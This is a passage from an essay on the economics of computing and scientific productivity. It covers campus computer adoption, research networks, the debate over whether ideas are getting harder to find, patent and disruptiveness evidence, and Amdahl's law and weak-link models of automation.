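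Comparing calculation-heavy subjects with others at the same university removes the effect of anything that helped the whole campus, such as a generous donor. Comparing that gap with the gap at a university still waiting for a computer removes the effect of national trends, such as a boom in physics. The classification uses papers from the early 1940s, so a subject cannot count as calculation-heavy just because it flourished after computers arrived.

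The table gives the main results. The top two rows use the triple-difference design to show how far calculation-heavy subjects pulled ahead of others within ten years. The bottom two use a simpler comparison of universities with and without computers, made separately for each subject in the physical and social sciences.

| Subjects | Publications | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences: calculation-heavy subjects relative to others | +15% | +22% |
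| Social sciences: calculation-heavy subjects relative to others | +10% | +32% |
| Subjects near the top for calculation before computers (90th percentile) | +31% | +51% |
| Subjects near the bottom (10th percentile) | +17% | +24% |

The 24 percent rise in citations per paper in the bottom row is somewhat suspicious, because it is large for subjects that had made little use of calculation. Computers may have helped more widely than the triple-difference design can detect, or universities that got computers early may have been improving for other reasons, which the simpler comparison does not fully remove. The gap between the bottom two rows is more trustworthy than either row alone, since a general improvement at these universities could explain it only by favouring the subjects that had used calculation most in the 1940s.

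A windfall could still have done that if a university bought a computer and hired numerical analysts as part of the same push. Aldighieri and Malpassi reply that money for computers often came from sources that paid only for equipment. But they also find the number of authors rose more in calculation-heavy subjects than in others. Some of the extra papers therefore came from extra people, so output per scientist probably rose less than the table suggests.

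In the life and health sciences, the triple-difference estimates show no clear effect. Yet a census in the National Academies' *Digital Computers in the Life Sciences* found that about one in three life scientists used computing in the academic year 1966–67, at a total cost of more than $18 million a year. The design relies on how much a subject calculated in the early 1940s to predict whether its researchers would take up computers, and in these fields that was a poor predictor.

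### Ideas that were waiting for a machine

Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that a shortage of computation had held up scientists' work more than a shortage of ideas had, and that computers allowed this work to go ahead. Part of their evidence is how quickly the gains came. Economists who study technologies such as electricity expect decades of reorganisation before the benefits show. If scientists had needed to think of new questions first, the gains from computers should also have taken a long time, but papers and citations rose within years.

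The reference lists of computer papers support the same conclusion. Most of the works they cited were as recent as those cited in other papers, or slightly more recent, but their oldest reference was on average 1.3 years older. That reference also scored 32 percent higher on a measure of being a "sleeping beauty", a paper that few people cite for years before many do. Unlike Mendel's laws in Bush's example, some of this neglected work may have been well known but too laborious to use.

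Once a computer arrived, a university's research also shifted towards simulation and papers about methods, especially numerical ones. Theory seems to have gained too, though this is less certain. In plasma physics, a typical example, physicists had long had the equations and could now solve them. The share of empirical papers fell, although their number kept rising. Simulation started from almost nothing and made up only about 1 percent of the classified papers between 1951 and 1969.

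Computer papers were also between 18 and 32 percent more novel, as measured by unusual combinations of journals in their references. A physics paper that cites a statistics journal would score higher on this measure, whether or not the combination produced a useful result. Later authors tended to cite computer papers for methods and concepts, and less often as evidence for a fact. Methods attract many citations, but this explains only about a tenth of the computer papers' citation advantage.

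The rise in both the number of papers and the citations per paper is harder to dismiss. If computers had only made papers easier to produce, the average paper should have got worse. An influx of stronger scientists could also have raised both, though, and Aldighieri and Malpassi accept that some researchers may have moved to be near a computer. Their interpretation is still the most natural one for the pattern across subjects. It also gives broader support to what Licklider had noticed in himself, that he often chose problems by how feasible they were.

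However, scientists could run out of problems that they already knew how to solve and needed only a computer to work through. If much of the early gain came from such problems, later gains would have to come from new ideas or much larger machines. Meteorologists, for example, had Richardson's method before they had a computer, but after 1950 they had to improve on it.

### What more computing power buys

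The triple-difference estimates are based only on whether a university had a computer. But the universities in the study ended up with from 1 to 83 installations, and the machines became far more powerful over time. The effect after ten years therefore combines the effect of having a computer with that of having better ones. Dividing it by the growth in computing power would not give a rate of return.

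Some of the relationship follows from the calculations themselves. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and works out how conditions in each box change from one moment to the next. Halving the width, depth and height of the boxes makes eight times as many of them. The model must usually also take time steps half as long, or the calculation becomes unstable, so the work rises 16-fold. In general:

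**computing needed ∝ (fineness of the grid)<sup>4</sup>**

A 100,000-fold increase in computing power thus allows a grid about 18 times finer. From 1945 to 1970, computing power grew by an average of about 58 percent a year, but the grid it could support became only about 12 percent finer each year. The computation needed to solve a set of simultaneous equations by the standard method rises only with the cube of the number of unknowns, so the same increase in computing power allows about 46 times as many unknowns.

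These are still impressive improvements, and a better algorithm can do better than the exponents imply. But a finer grid is only a means to a better forecast, which also depends on how well meteorologists have measured today's weather and how well they understand clouds. Making the grid finer doesn't by itself improve either. A scientist can therefore make full use of a machine 100,000 times faster and get an improvement several orders of magnitude smaller.

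### A network for people without colleagues

From the early 1980s, computers also helped scientists reach one another. BITNET, an early network for universities, began in May 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale. Ten years later it connected about 1,400 organisations in 49 countries. The internet later displaced it.

Scientists were clearly collaborating more and at greater distances. One study reviewed in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) found that the average distance between co-authors doubled, from 78 miles in 1981 to 159 in 1999. But most earlier research either compared periods before and after email became common, without data on when each scientist got access, or relied on scientists' own reports of how much they used it.

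Ding and colleagues followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions over 25 years. They knew when each institution joined BITNET and when it got an internet domain name, so they could see whether scientists' work changed after their institution connected. Nearly all of the top 25 institutions had BITNET within about five years, but only half of those outside the top 50 had joined by 1990.

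Women benefited more than men, both in papers published and in new co-authors. Scientists early or midway through their careers gained, but those late in their careers did not. Output also rose at middle-ranking institutions and, in some estimates, at lower-ranking ones. The quality of papers rose for scientists at the top institutions and for those early in their careers. In an earlier study of BITNET in electrical engineering, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb also found that collaboration increased most at middle-ranking universities.

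Ding and colleagues had expected roughly this. A professor at a leading university can find a collaborator down the corridor, but somebody at a small college often can't, and women faced more obstacles to moving for a job. The network helped people with few colleagues most, much as the campus computer had most helped subjects limited by how much calculation they could do.

The design has weaknesses. It records when a network became available and assumes that scientists used it. The sample also over-represents the fields and generations of life scientists that supplied advisers to biotechnology companies. And if better communication leads to more collaboration, it can look like higher output unless a study divides the credit for each paper among its co-authors. For example, if two scientists who each write two papers a year alone start writing all four together, each is credited with four,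 although the total has not changed.

### Economics keeps its standards

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How the computer transformed economics. And didn't* describes how computers changed some parts of economics but not others. Economists had data and equations and were eager to use computers, so their subject might have been expected to change more than most. In 1948 Wassily Leontief thought governments might soon be able to use the ENIAC to calculate how much public work they needed to end a depression.

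Around 1970 Franco Modigliani was building a large statistical model of the American economy for the Federal Reserve, and he and other modellers badly wanted more computing power. They got it at the turn of the 1980s, just as their models were losing favour. Robert Lucas had argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under an old policy are a poor guide to a new one. A faster computer could estimate those relationships more precisely, but it could not make them hold under a new policy.

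Meanwhile, economists who studied individuals and firms turned to quasi-experiments, which use historical events that happen to resemble controlled trials. These studies require very little computing. The campus-computer study is a quasi-experiment, although Aldighieri and Malpassi also used language models to sort 1.3 million papers.

Computers changed economic theory even less. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and physicists and biologists came to accept simulation. But economists who prove a result with a computer's help tend to hide the fact in print, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, and journals tolerate simulation mainly as an illustration or where nobody can find an exact solution. Experimental economics and mechanism design, which designs the rules of auctions and other markets, did bring computers into the mainstream of economics. They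 had suitable software, customers among policymakers, and methods that other economists respected. Simulations of economies with many interacting agents remained at the margins.

This is compatible with the large gains for the social sciences in the campus study, despite some tension between the two. Before 1970, computers took over statistical work that social scientists already considered legitimate. The later disappointments came mostly where a computer could produce an answer quickly but the profession did not accept that kind of answer.

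Anthropologists were more relaxed about computers. During the 1980s they took personal computers into the field, sometimes with solar-charged batteries, and used them mainly to type up notes and run basic statistics. Enthusiasts complained of "new tools for old jobs". According to Savage Minds, much of this use was so ordinary that publications often did not mention it. Searching those publications for computer-related words would therefore have missed much of it.

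One anthropologist who replied to the post had a different experience. In the late 1960s, he had waited at least 24 hours to learn that his program had a mistake. By the time of his reply, he was studying the networks among some 7,000 people in Japanese advertising and could try out one idea after another in minutes. This is close to what Licklider had wanted, and it was possible because he could work with the computer interactively, which a faster machine in a locked room would not have allowed.

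### From one campus to all of science

Suppose a good physicist leaves Chicago in 1953 to use the computer at New York University. The move itself raises New York's output and lowers Chicago's by the same amount, so science as a whole gains only what the computer adds to the physicist's work. But in a comparison between the two universities, the move is also counted twice, once as New York's gain and once as Chicago's loss.

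The estimates could also be too low. If somebody at New York publishes a better numerical method and physicists at Chicago adopt it, both universities improve and the difference between them shrinks. Such borrowing may be the most valuable effect of computers on growth. Aldighieri and Malpassi point out that sharing between campuses would lower their estimates, but they cannot tell from their data by how much.

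Citations raise a further problem because they partly rank papers against one another. Only 1 percent of papers can be in the top 1 percent, however good science becomes. Once every university has a computer, having one no longer gives an advantage in the rankings, and there are no universities without one left for comparison. Citations from other scientists are also not the same as better technology. Computer papers were no more likely than others to be cited in patents. That is a crude test, since science can reach industry in other ways, but it gives no reason to treat a 20 percent gain in citations as an equal gain in anything that would raise economic growth.

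Among the papers that mentioned computers, about 63 percent used them as tools for some other subject. Fewer than 3 percent studied the computer itself, and another 5 or 6 percent described hardware or software. Most of these scientists only used computers, and any feedback they gave to the people who built the machines would not appear in their own publications, so data of this kind show almost none of it.

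Scientists sometimes contributed a good deal to computing in return. At the end of the Second World War, the physicist J.D. Bernal was planning a group at Birkbeck College in London to study crystals with X-rays, and its calculations were too laborious to do comfortably by hand. Johnson traces the development of Britain's best-selling early business computer to that problem. A count of papers would include the additional work on crystals but miss this contribution to computing.

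## Has research productivity fallen, and in what sense?

Scientists who got computers published more, yet over roughly the same decades the American economy got less growth from each researcher. Both can be true because many papers never affect any product. But economists disagree about the decline in growth per researcher. Some think invention is as productive as it was fifty years ago, and that the problem lies in what happens after something is invented.

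### The American economy since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues measure research output as the average growth of total factor productivity in each decade. They measure research effort as investment in intellectual property products, a category in the national accounts, divided by the average income of men with at least four years of college.

This method corrects for rising wages and also allows, to some extent, for differences in talent. A country that doubles its number of researchers probably has to hire less able ones. If their pay is lower, they add less to total spending, so each counts as less than one researcher. A post on the blog Nintil questions whether this works in universities, where a mediocre scientist may earn as much as a brilliant one, but finds it more plausible in industry.

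By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year. These figures come from the 2017 working paper. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the social resilience of science, cites the same 41-fold fall from the 2020 article.

Research and development (R&D) makes up most of the spending, but the category also includes software, music, books and films. A bank's new accounting software counts as research effort, so some of the money Americans spent on using computers appears as extra research.

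Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. It therefore fell almost fivefold from the 1960s to the 1980s, when few researchers had a computer of their own, and much more slowly once most of them did. It rose slightly in the 1990s, when growth recovered and rose by more than research effort did.

The timing of the 1996 to 2004 recovery is weak evidence that computers caused it. Growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, which makes the earlier period look worse regardless of what computers did later. Many people at the time credited computers and spoke of a "new economy", but the economist Robert Gordon regards the recovery as a temporary blip.

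### Crops, medicine and firms

Research productivity could fall in national figures even if it stayed constant in each line of research. Suppose ten teams each improve one product by 2 percent a year. Later there are a hundred teams and a hundred products, and each product still improves by 2 percent a year. Research effort has risen tenfold and growth hasn't changed, but no team has become less productive. Some growth theorists had used this argument to defend models in which research productivity stays constant, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies and firms.

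The table gives some of their results. Where a row has two figures, they measured research effort in two ways.

| What improved | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 9 or 16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 11 or 21 |
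| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Cancer mortality | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% | 116 or 12 |
| Heart disease mortality | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | 19 or 10 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

The evidence from crops is fairly strong, because yields and agricultural research are both well recorded and seven of the eight estimates show a fall in research productivity. According to an essay in an OECD volume, progress in American agriculture has also slowed by broader measures, and a changing climate or more pests cannot easily explain the slowdown.

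The disease results are harder to interpret because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting scientific articles or clinical trials. Articles are an odd measure of effort, since they can also be seen as what scientists produce, which is how Aldighieri and Malpassi treated them. If computers helped cancer researchers write 15 percent more articles while mortality improved at the same pace as before, this method would show 15 percent more effort and a fall in productivity. The choice between articles and trials also matters, since productivity in cancer research as a whole halves every 12 years by one count and every 116 years by the other. In two of the cancer series, productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a field can get easier for a while.

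The evidence from firms is the broadest and probably the least convincing. Bloom and colleagues compared each listed company's R&D spending with the growth of its sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Among the 469 companies they could follow over three decades, sales growth per unit of research effort fell 9.2-fold, and only 12 percent of the companies improved. But a very large company can rarely double its sales in a few years, as a young one can, so we would expect this ratio to fall in firms that last three decades even if their laboratories stayed equally inventive. According to Nintil, a later study applied the method to firms in Germany and China and found the same decline, but the same objection may apply.

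### An idea as a percentage

Of these calculations, only the one for new drugs counts inventions. Bloom and colleagues define the unit of an idea so that a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth. One idea might be whatever raises productivity by a hundredth of a percent, so slower growth means fewer ideas by definition.

A rough calculation for the American economy shows that most of the fall in research productivity remains when growth is measured in absolute gains instead of percentages. Total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.5 percent a year and about tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 1 percent gain at the end was about three times as large in absolute terms as one at the start. Counting absolute gains therefore shrinks the fall over that period from 41-fold to about 14-fold. The same correction leaves a fall of at least fourfold between the 1960s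 and the 2000s.

Falling research productivity also does not mean that growth must fall. Bloom and colleagues describe the difficulty with one number, β, the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1 percent. When growth is steady,

**growth rate = growth rate of research effort ÷ β**

They estimate β for the whole economy at 3.4, so research effort growing 5 percent a year can sustain growth of about 1.5 percent. If effort stopped growing, technology would still improve, but more and more slowly.

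When growth is steady, research productivity falls as fast as research effort rises, so the decline of 5 percent a year reflects how quickly Americans expanded research as well as how hard the problems were. A country that had expanded research by 2 percent a year would have grown more slowly and seen a smaller decline over the same period.

Nintil goes further and suggests that nothing may have gone wrong. Research inputs have grown exponentially for as far back as the data go, and the trends look about the same throughout. Perhaps steady scientific progress has always needed exponentially growing inputs, and the models that led economists to expect otherwise were wrong.

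*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a post on a forum about progress, argues that if difficulty were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries ahead of them. Growth has instead sped up over most of history, so people's ability to find ideas must generally have risen faster than the difficulty of finding them. That seems right, but the post counts having more people looking as part of this ability, so the long acceleration could owe more to population than to tools.

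### Patents per research dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, so they cannot tell a shortage of inventions from a failure to use them. If plant breeders kept producing better seeds, but farmers didn't hear of them or were afraid to risk a harvest on them, yields would stagnate and the breeders would seem to have become less productive. Asterisk uses this example to explain why economists should measure invention separately.

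In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used patents to study two steps separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth. They matched confidential Census records of nearly all private American employers outside farming to the patents those firms applied for between 1977 and 2016.

Research spending, adjusted for inflation, roughly tripled over the period, but patents rose faster, so firms got about 1.5 times as many patents per research dollar at the end as at the start. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices. Graduates' wages rose faster than those prices, so dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, would have shown a larger increase in patents relative to spending.

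Listed companies, the firms in the Bloom study, were an exception. Their patents per dollar fell, and their share of American patents also fell, from 63 to 55 percent. A study of listed companies alone could therefore make a shift of invention to other firms look like a general decline.

Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its R&D spending by 10 percent typically got about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the increase was about 4.6 percent. They also tested whether firms' patenting had fallen over time relative to their research inputs. Using several measures of patents and inputs, they found a clear long-run decline in only two of 18 comparisons. However, one of those two is the most obvious comparison, between patents granted and reported R&D spending, so the result is less one-sided than the count suggests.

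The second step had not weakened either. From 1977 to 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. From 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. After allowing for patents and for the size and age of firms, however, growth in sales per worker declined from the early 1990s on.

The first version by Fort and colleagues, released in April 2025, reached much the same conclusions. Asterisk's article on that version reported that firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. The revision makes the more cautious claim that breakthroughs per dollar surged, then fell back, but ended above their starting level.

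### Can both studies be right?

Studies that find rising research productivity and studies that find falling productivity can both be right to some extent, because they calculate different ratios. Suppose 10 researchers add 10 patents a year to a stock of 100, so the stock grows by 10 percent a year. Later, 20 researchers add 24 patents a year to a stock of 400. Each researcher now produces 20 percent more patents, but the stock grows by only 6 percent a year, with twice as many researchers. Percentage growth per researcher, which Bloom and colleagues measure, has fallen by 70 percent.

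Fort and colleagues accept that more patents per dollar need not mean faster growth in the stock of ideas, but they say the growth rate of the American patent stock did rise over the period, with large swings. Research spending rose too, however. Patents per dollar increased 1.5-fold over forty years, which is probably too little to keep percentage growth per research dollar steady, because that would require patents per dollar to increase in proportion to the stock of patents.

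The disagreement depends partly on how much each patent improves technology. The patent data are compatible with a fall in research productivity if each patent adds a fixed amount to what people can do, but they contradict it if each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage. Growth economists have often assumed a fixed percentage, because a fairly steady number of patents accompanied steady economic growth for most of the twentieth century.

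### Do patents measure ideas?

Economists in the 1980s and 1990s found that patents per researcher had been falling, in America and in other countries, and built models to explain why discovery was getting harder. Patents per researcher have since risen, which may be partly because firms became keener to patent. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of research output, since firms keep many inventions secret, most patents are worth little, and the number of patents also depends on law and habit.

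*Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that patents must be a poor measure of innovation because they rose steeply while productivity growth did not. It also cites Anne-Marie Knott's finding that corporate revenue per dollar of R&D fell by 65 percent in thirty years. But the argument about patents holds only if real inventions would have shown up in productivity growth, which Fort and colleagues question.

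Their better defence is that they also tried to measure quality. Citations from other firms' patents rose relative to R&D spending, even among listed companies. They also count a patent as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that others followed it. This test probably picks out many important inventions, but it could also favour a field that is acquiring a new vocabulary, as computing was when breakthroughs surged.

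The link between a firm's patents and its growth also suggests that patents have not become emptier, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A firm with a popular product may sell more and patent more without the patents causing the sales. A patent that only keeps a rival out of the market can also increase its owner's sales while adding nothing to the economy. Bloom and colleagues mention such "defensive" research as a possible cause of the decline. It would produce many patents and faster growth for the firms that own them, but disappointing growth in the economy as a whole.

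New drugs are a useful check because they can be counted directly rather than inferred from economic growth. The number of new drugs per unit of research effort halved every twenty years. Stricter testing could explain part of that decline, but weak competition among drug companies would not by itself remove an approved drug from the count.

### Where the growth may have gone

Asterisk argues that inventions kept coming but markets became worse at using them. A country's productivity is an average over its firms, weighted by market share, so it rises when more productive firms gain market share from less productive ones. Ryan Decker and his co-authors found that the typical American firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate, while less productive firms gained market share.

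Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates compared four possible causes of the loss of dynamism: taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, and the rate at which lagging firms catch up with the leader in their industry. They attribute almost all of the loss to slower catching up. They interpret this as knowledge spreading less readily from leaders to followers, but Asterisk notes that in their model the slowdown could come from anything that keeps followers behind, such as regulation or a leader's market power.

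Fort and colleagues are more tentative than Asterisk. They suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, and they note that companies with over 10,000 employees produced 59 percent of breakthroughs in the 1990s but about 70 percent in the 2010s. Such companies might be able to shut out competitors, but Fort and colleagues do not test this. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that half of recent productivity growth came from market share moving to high-markup firms, which is also hard to reconcile with a simple account of worsening markets.

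Timing is a bigger problem. Research productivity fell about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s and another 1.7-fold after that, for a total of 41-fold. The patent data begin in 1977, and the growth that patents do not explain held up until the early 1990s. Weaker competition since then could explain much of the recent disappointment, but it cannot explain the much larger decline that came earlier. The patent data therefore challenge the Bloom study mainly for the years of the personal computer, when the decline it found was mildest.

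### More to learn before starting

Benjamin Jones (2005) offers an older explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*. He argues that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, who wrote the study with Bloom.) Researchers can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising, which means they need colleagues for the parts they don't know. Either way, each invention takes more researcher time.

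Benjamin Jones derived six predictions from a model of this process and found that data on individual inventors were consistent with all six. Over time, inventors were older when they first patented, and teams grew larger. The model would also explain longer doctorates and more collaboration in universities.

*Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay, objects that discoveries often make old knowledge unnecessary. An astronomer who wanted to improve on Copernicus could replace his circles with ellipses without mastering the Ptolemaic system that Copernicus had overthrown, and chemists don't study alchemy. These few examples show that the burden need not always grow, but they don't show that it has shrunk on average. The rising age of first-time inventors suggests that it has not.

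Team size is harder to interpret for the computing years. Networks such as BITNET made it easier to work with people elsewhere, so scientists may have formed larger teams even if they had no more to learn than before. Computers could also raise or lower the burden of knowledge. Bush's memex was supposed to relieve researchers of remembering where things were, but a biologist who now has to learn programming has one more subject to study.

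### Fewer disruptive papers

In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Park and co-authors reported that new work has become less likely to displace earlier work. They used the CD index, which compares later works that cite a paper with later works that cite the paper's own references. The score moves towards +1, meaning the paper is more disruptive, when later works cite the paper but not its references, and towards −1 when they cite both. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such studies, begins with a 2017 study in which Funk and Owen-Smith found declining disruptiveness among 2.9 million American patents from 1977 to 2005.

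Holst and co-authors argued in 2024 that missing data caused the reported decline in disruptiveness. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, it shows no predecessors for later works to cite, so the paper gets the maximum score of +1 as soon as one later work cites it. If old papers lack reference lists more often than new ones, average disruptiveness will appear to fall even when science hasn't changed.

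*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that the decline survives in Holst's own corrected models, for both papers and patents, and is statistically significant in every version. This is good evidence against the claim that there was no decline, but statistical significance is a poor measure of the decline's size, because with millions of works even a very small decline would be significant. The other studies listed in the reply report declines of very different sizes. One finds that the index fell by between 79 and nearly 100 percent, depending on the field, for patents from 1980 to 2010. Another, which tracks how quickly the central concepts of physics and the social sciences change, finds a slowdown of about 16 percent over half a century.

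*Below the Surface* reports that critics also dispute the definition of the index, but mostly contest the large size of the decline. Computers may have influenced the index too. Someone who can search the literature in seconds will probably cite more papers, and longer reference lists make it more likely that a later paper shares a reference with the work it builds on.

A real decline could have causes other than a shortage of ideas. In very large fields, so many papers appear that readers rely on the established ones and are less likely to notice new work, much as Bush had feared. Larger teams may also contribute, since a study of 65 million papers, patents and software products found that large teams tend to develop existing ideas, while small teams tend to produce more disruptive work. In any case, the index measures how later authors cite a work, not its worth or the effort that went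 into it, so it can't settle whether research productivity has fallen.

### What computers would have had to do

Bloom and colleagues prefer the interpretation that research became harder faster than computers and all other new tools could offset. The gains measured on campuses are small compared with the fall in research productivity. Even if all researchers had gained the 31 percent that Aldighieri and Malpassi found in the most calculation-heavy subjects, and the gain had carried over fully into economic growth, the fall since the 1960s would have been eightfold instead of a little over tenfold.

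If Fort and colleagues are right, computers helped research much more, at least after 1977. Firms got more patents per research dollar even though the easier inventions were presumably gone, so something was making inventors more effective. Computers are an obvious candidate. The benefit would then have been lost between the patent and its effect on the economy, where faster laboratory computers could do little to help.

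But computers also opened a new field of invention. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, while the share from the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, reached 37 percent. A young field with many easy inventions would raise the number of patents per dollar even if computers did not help researchers in other fields. Comparing patents per dollar within older fields would help separate this effect from that of computers as research aids.

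How much artificial researchers could raise growth depends on which of the two readings is right. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, takes the Bloom study to imply that a country could restore rapid growth by adding more and better researchers. If the constraint lies in markets, extra researchers would achieve less. Even on the first reading, adding them once would not be enough, because research effort has to keep doubling every 13 years to maintain the same growth.

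None of these studies explains why the difficulty of research projects should grow faster than the capacity of the tools. Nintil raises the same question and says it has no good explanation. It compares the particle accelerators at CERN with the laboratory of Marie and Pierre Curie. The accelerators are far more complex, but their builders had computers and better materials, which the Curies did not.

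## Why did vast gains in computing bring modest gains in research?

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described a limit on how much anyone can gain by speeding up part of a job. Other engineers wanted to build machines from many processors working side by side, but Amdahl objected that some steps in a program have to be done one after another, and extra processors don't speed those up. The same limit, now called Amdahl's law, applies to a scientist who gets a faster computer but has to do part of the work without it.

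Licklider estimated that 85 percent of his thinking time went on preparation. Suppose a computer speeds up all of the preparation and none of the rest. If p is the share of the work that gets faster, and k is how many times faster it gets, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)**

If a 100-hour job consists of 85 hours of preparation and 15 hours of thinking, making preparation ten times faster cuts it to 8.5 hours. The thinking still takes 15 hours, so the whole job takes 23.5 hours.

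| Preparation gets faster by a factor of | Hours for a 100-hour job | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| 1 million | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| infinity | 15.0 | 6.7 |

Going from ten times faster to a million times faster takes a 100,000-fold improvement, about as much as computers improved between 1945 and 1970. That improvement makes Licklider 1.6 times faster.

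Even so, a sevenfold gain would be far larger than the 15 to 31 percent increase in publications that Aldighieri and Malpassi found in calculation-heavy subjects. Much of what Licklider counted as preparation was probably work that the computers of the 1960s could not do. If computers had taken over only tasks that filled 20 percent of a scientist's time, even infinitely fast ones would have raised output by at most 25 percent. The comparison is rough, because not all of the extra papers came from saved time.

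### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but when calculations become faster, people do more of them and use some in place of other work. A chemist might simulate a thousand molecules instead of thinking hard about which ten to make.

The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies, and a surplus of one is useless. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Between 0 and 1, doing more of one task helps only up to a limit, because every task remains essential. Economists call the tasks that set the limit weak links. Michael Kremer built a model of this kind in 1993, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded after its rubber seals became brittle in the cold and leaked, a failure that the quality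 of its other parts could not make up for.

Charles Jones uses this reasoning to ask how much richer Americans would be if they had infinite software. His answer is about 2 percent, which assumes an elasticity of one half. At that value, and in suitable units,

**1 ÷ output = 1 ÷ software + 1 ÷ everything else**

In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total equals its input's share of national income. Software's share is about 2 percent. If software becomes infinite, its term disappears, and the right-hand side falls to 98 percent of its old value. Output therefore rises to 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, times its old level.

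For any income share s and any elasticity σ below 1, the rule is

**new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))<sup>σ ÷ (1 − σ)</sup>**

At an elasticity of one half the exponent is 1, and the formula has the same form as Amdahl's limit. Jones and Tonetti apply it to software and also to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy:

| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
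|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The gain from software is small in every row. For something as large as cognitive work, however, the size of the gain depends heavily on an elasticity that economists know only roughly.

In another of Jones's examples, 17 of the 20 links in a chain become infinitely strong. That is 85 percent of the links, which happens to match the share of his thinking time that Licklider spent on preparation. If the links have equal shares of income, output rises 6.7-fold at an elasticity of one half, but only about 2.3-fold at 0.3.

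The software calculation holds the output of everything else constant, so it omits what programmers could produce in other jobs once they were no longer needed to write software. If they moved to those jobs, the gain at an elasticity of one half would be about 4 percent instead of 2. The income share also measures only what more software would add. By the same formula, an economy with no software would produce nothing, so people can depend completely on computers and still gain little from better ones.

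The evidence that the elasticity is below 1 is reasonably good. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They also cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, though some recent estimates are as high as 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when machines get cheaper, so the elasticity between tasks should be even lower.

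These figures describe the whole economy, and laboratories could be different. The closest evidence on research comes from Growiec and colleagues, who found that researchers and their equipment are complements. Jones also points out that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

### Automation without acceleration

Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines contributed substantially to economic growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023, although weak links might seem to imply otherwise. Total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year over that period.

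They separate three sources of this growth: machines getting better at their tasks, people getting better at theirs, and everything else improving, for example through better products or less waste. A firm automates a task, handing it from people to machines, once the machine costs no more than the worker.

At that moment the firm saves nothing, because the machine and the worker cost the same, but the benefit grows over time. If the machine improves by 3.6 percent a year and the worker would not have improved, the machine does twice as much as the worker after twenty years. Whether automation caused that gain is partly a matter of definition. Jones and Tonetti compare it to asking how much growth comes from new firms such as Apple, which is very little if we count only their first year and a great deal if we also count everything they did afterwards.

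In their accounting,

**productivity growth = improvement in people and everything else + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)**

They cannot observe how fast machines improved, so they work it out from what they can measure:

1. The productivity of labour, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. Part of that came from people concentrating on fewer tasks. If machines take over half of what people do, there are twice as many people for each task that is left. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, this alone would have raised the productivity of labour by 2.4 percent a year.
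3. That leaves about −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other improvements combined.
4. Machines must therefore account for the whole 1.2 percent and slightly more. They received 35 percent of income on average, so they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

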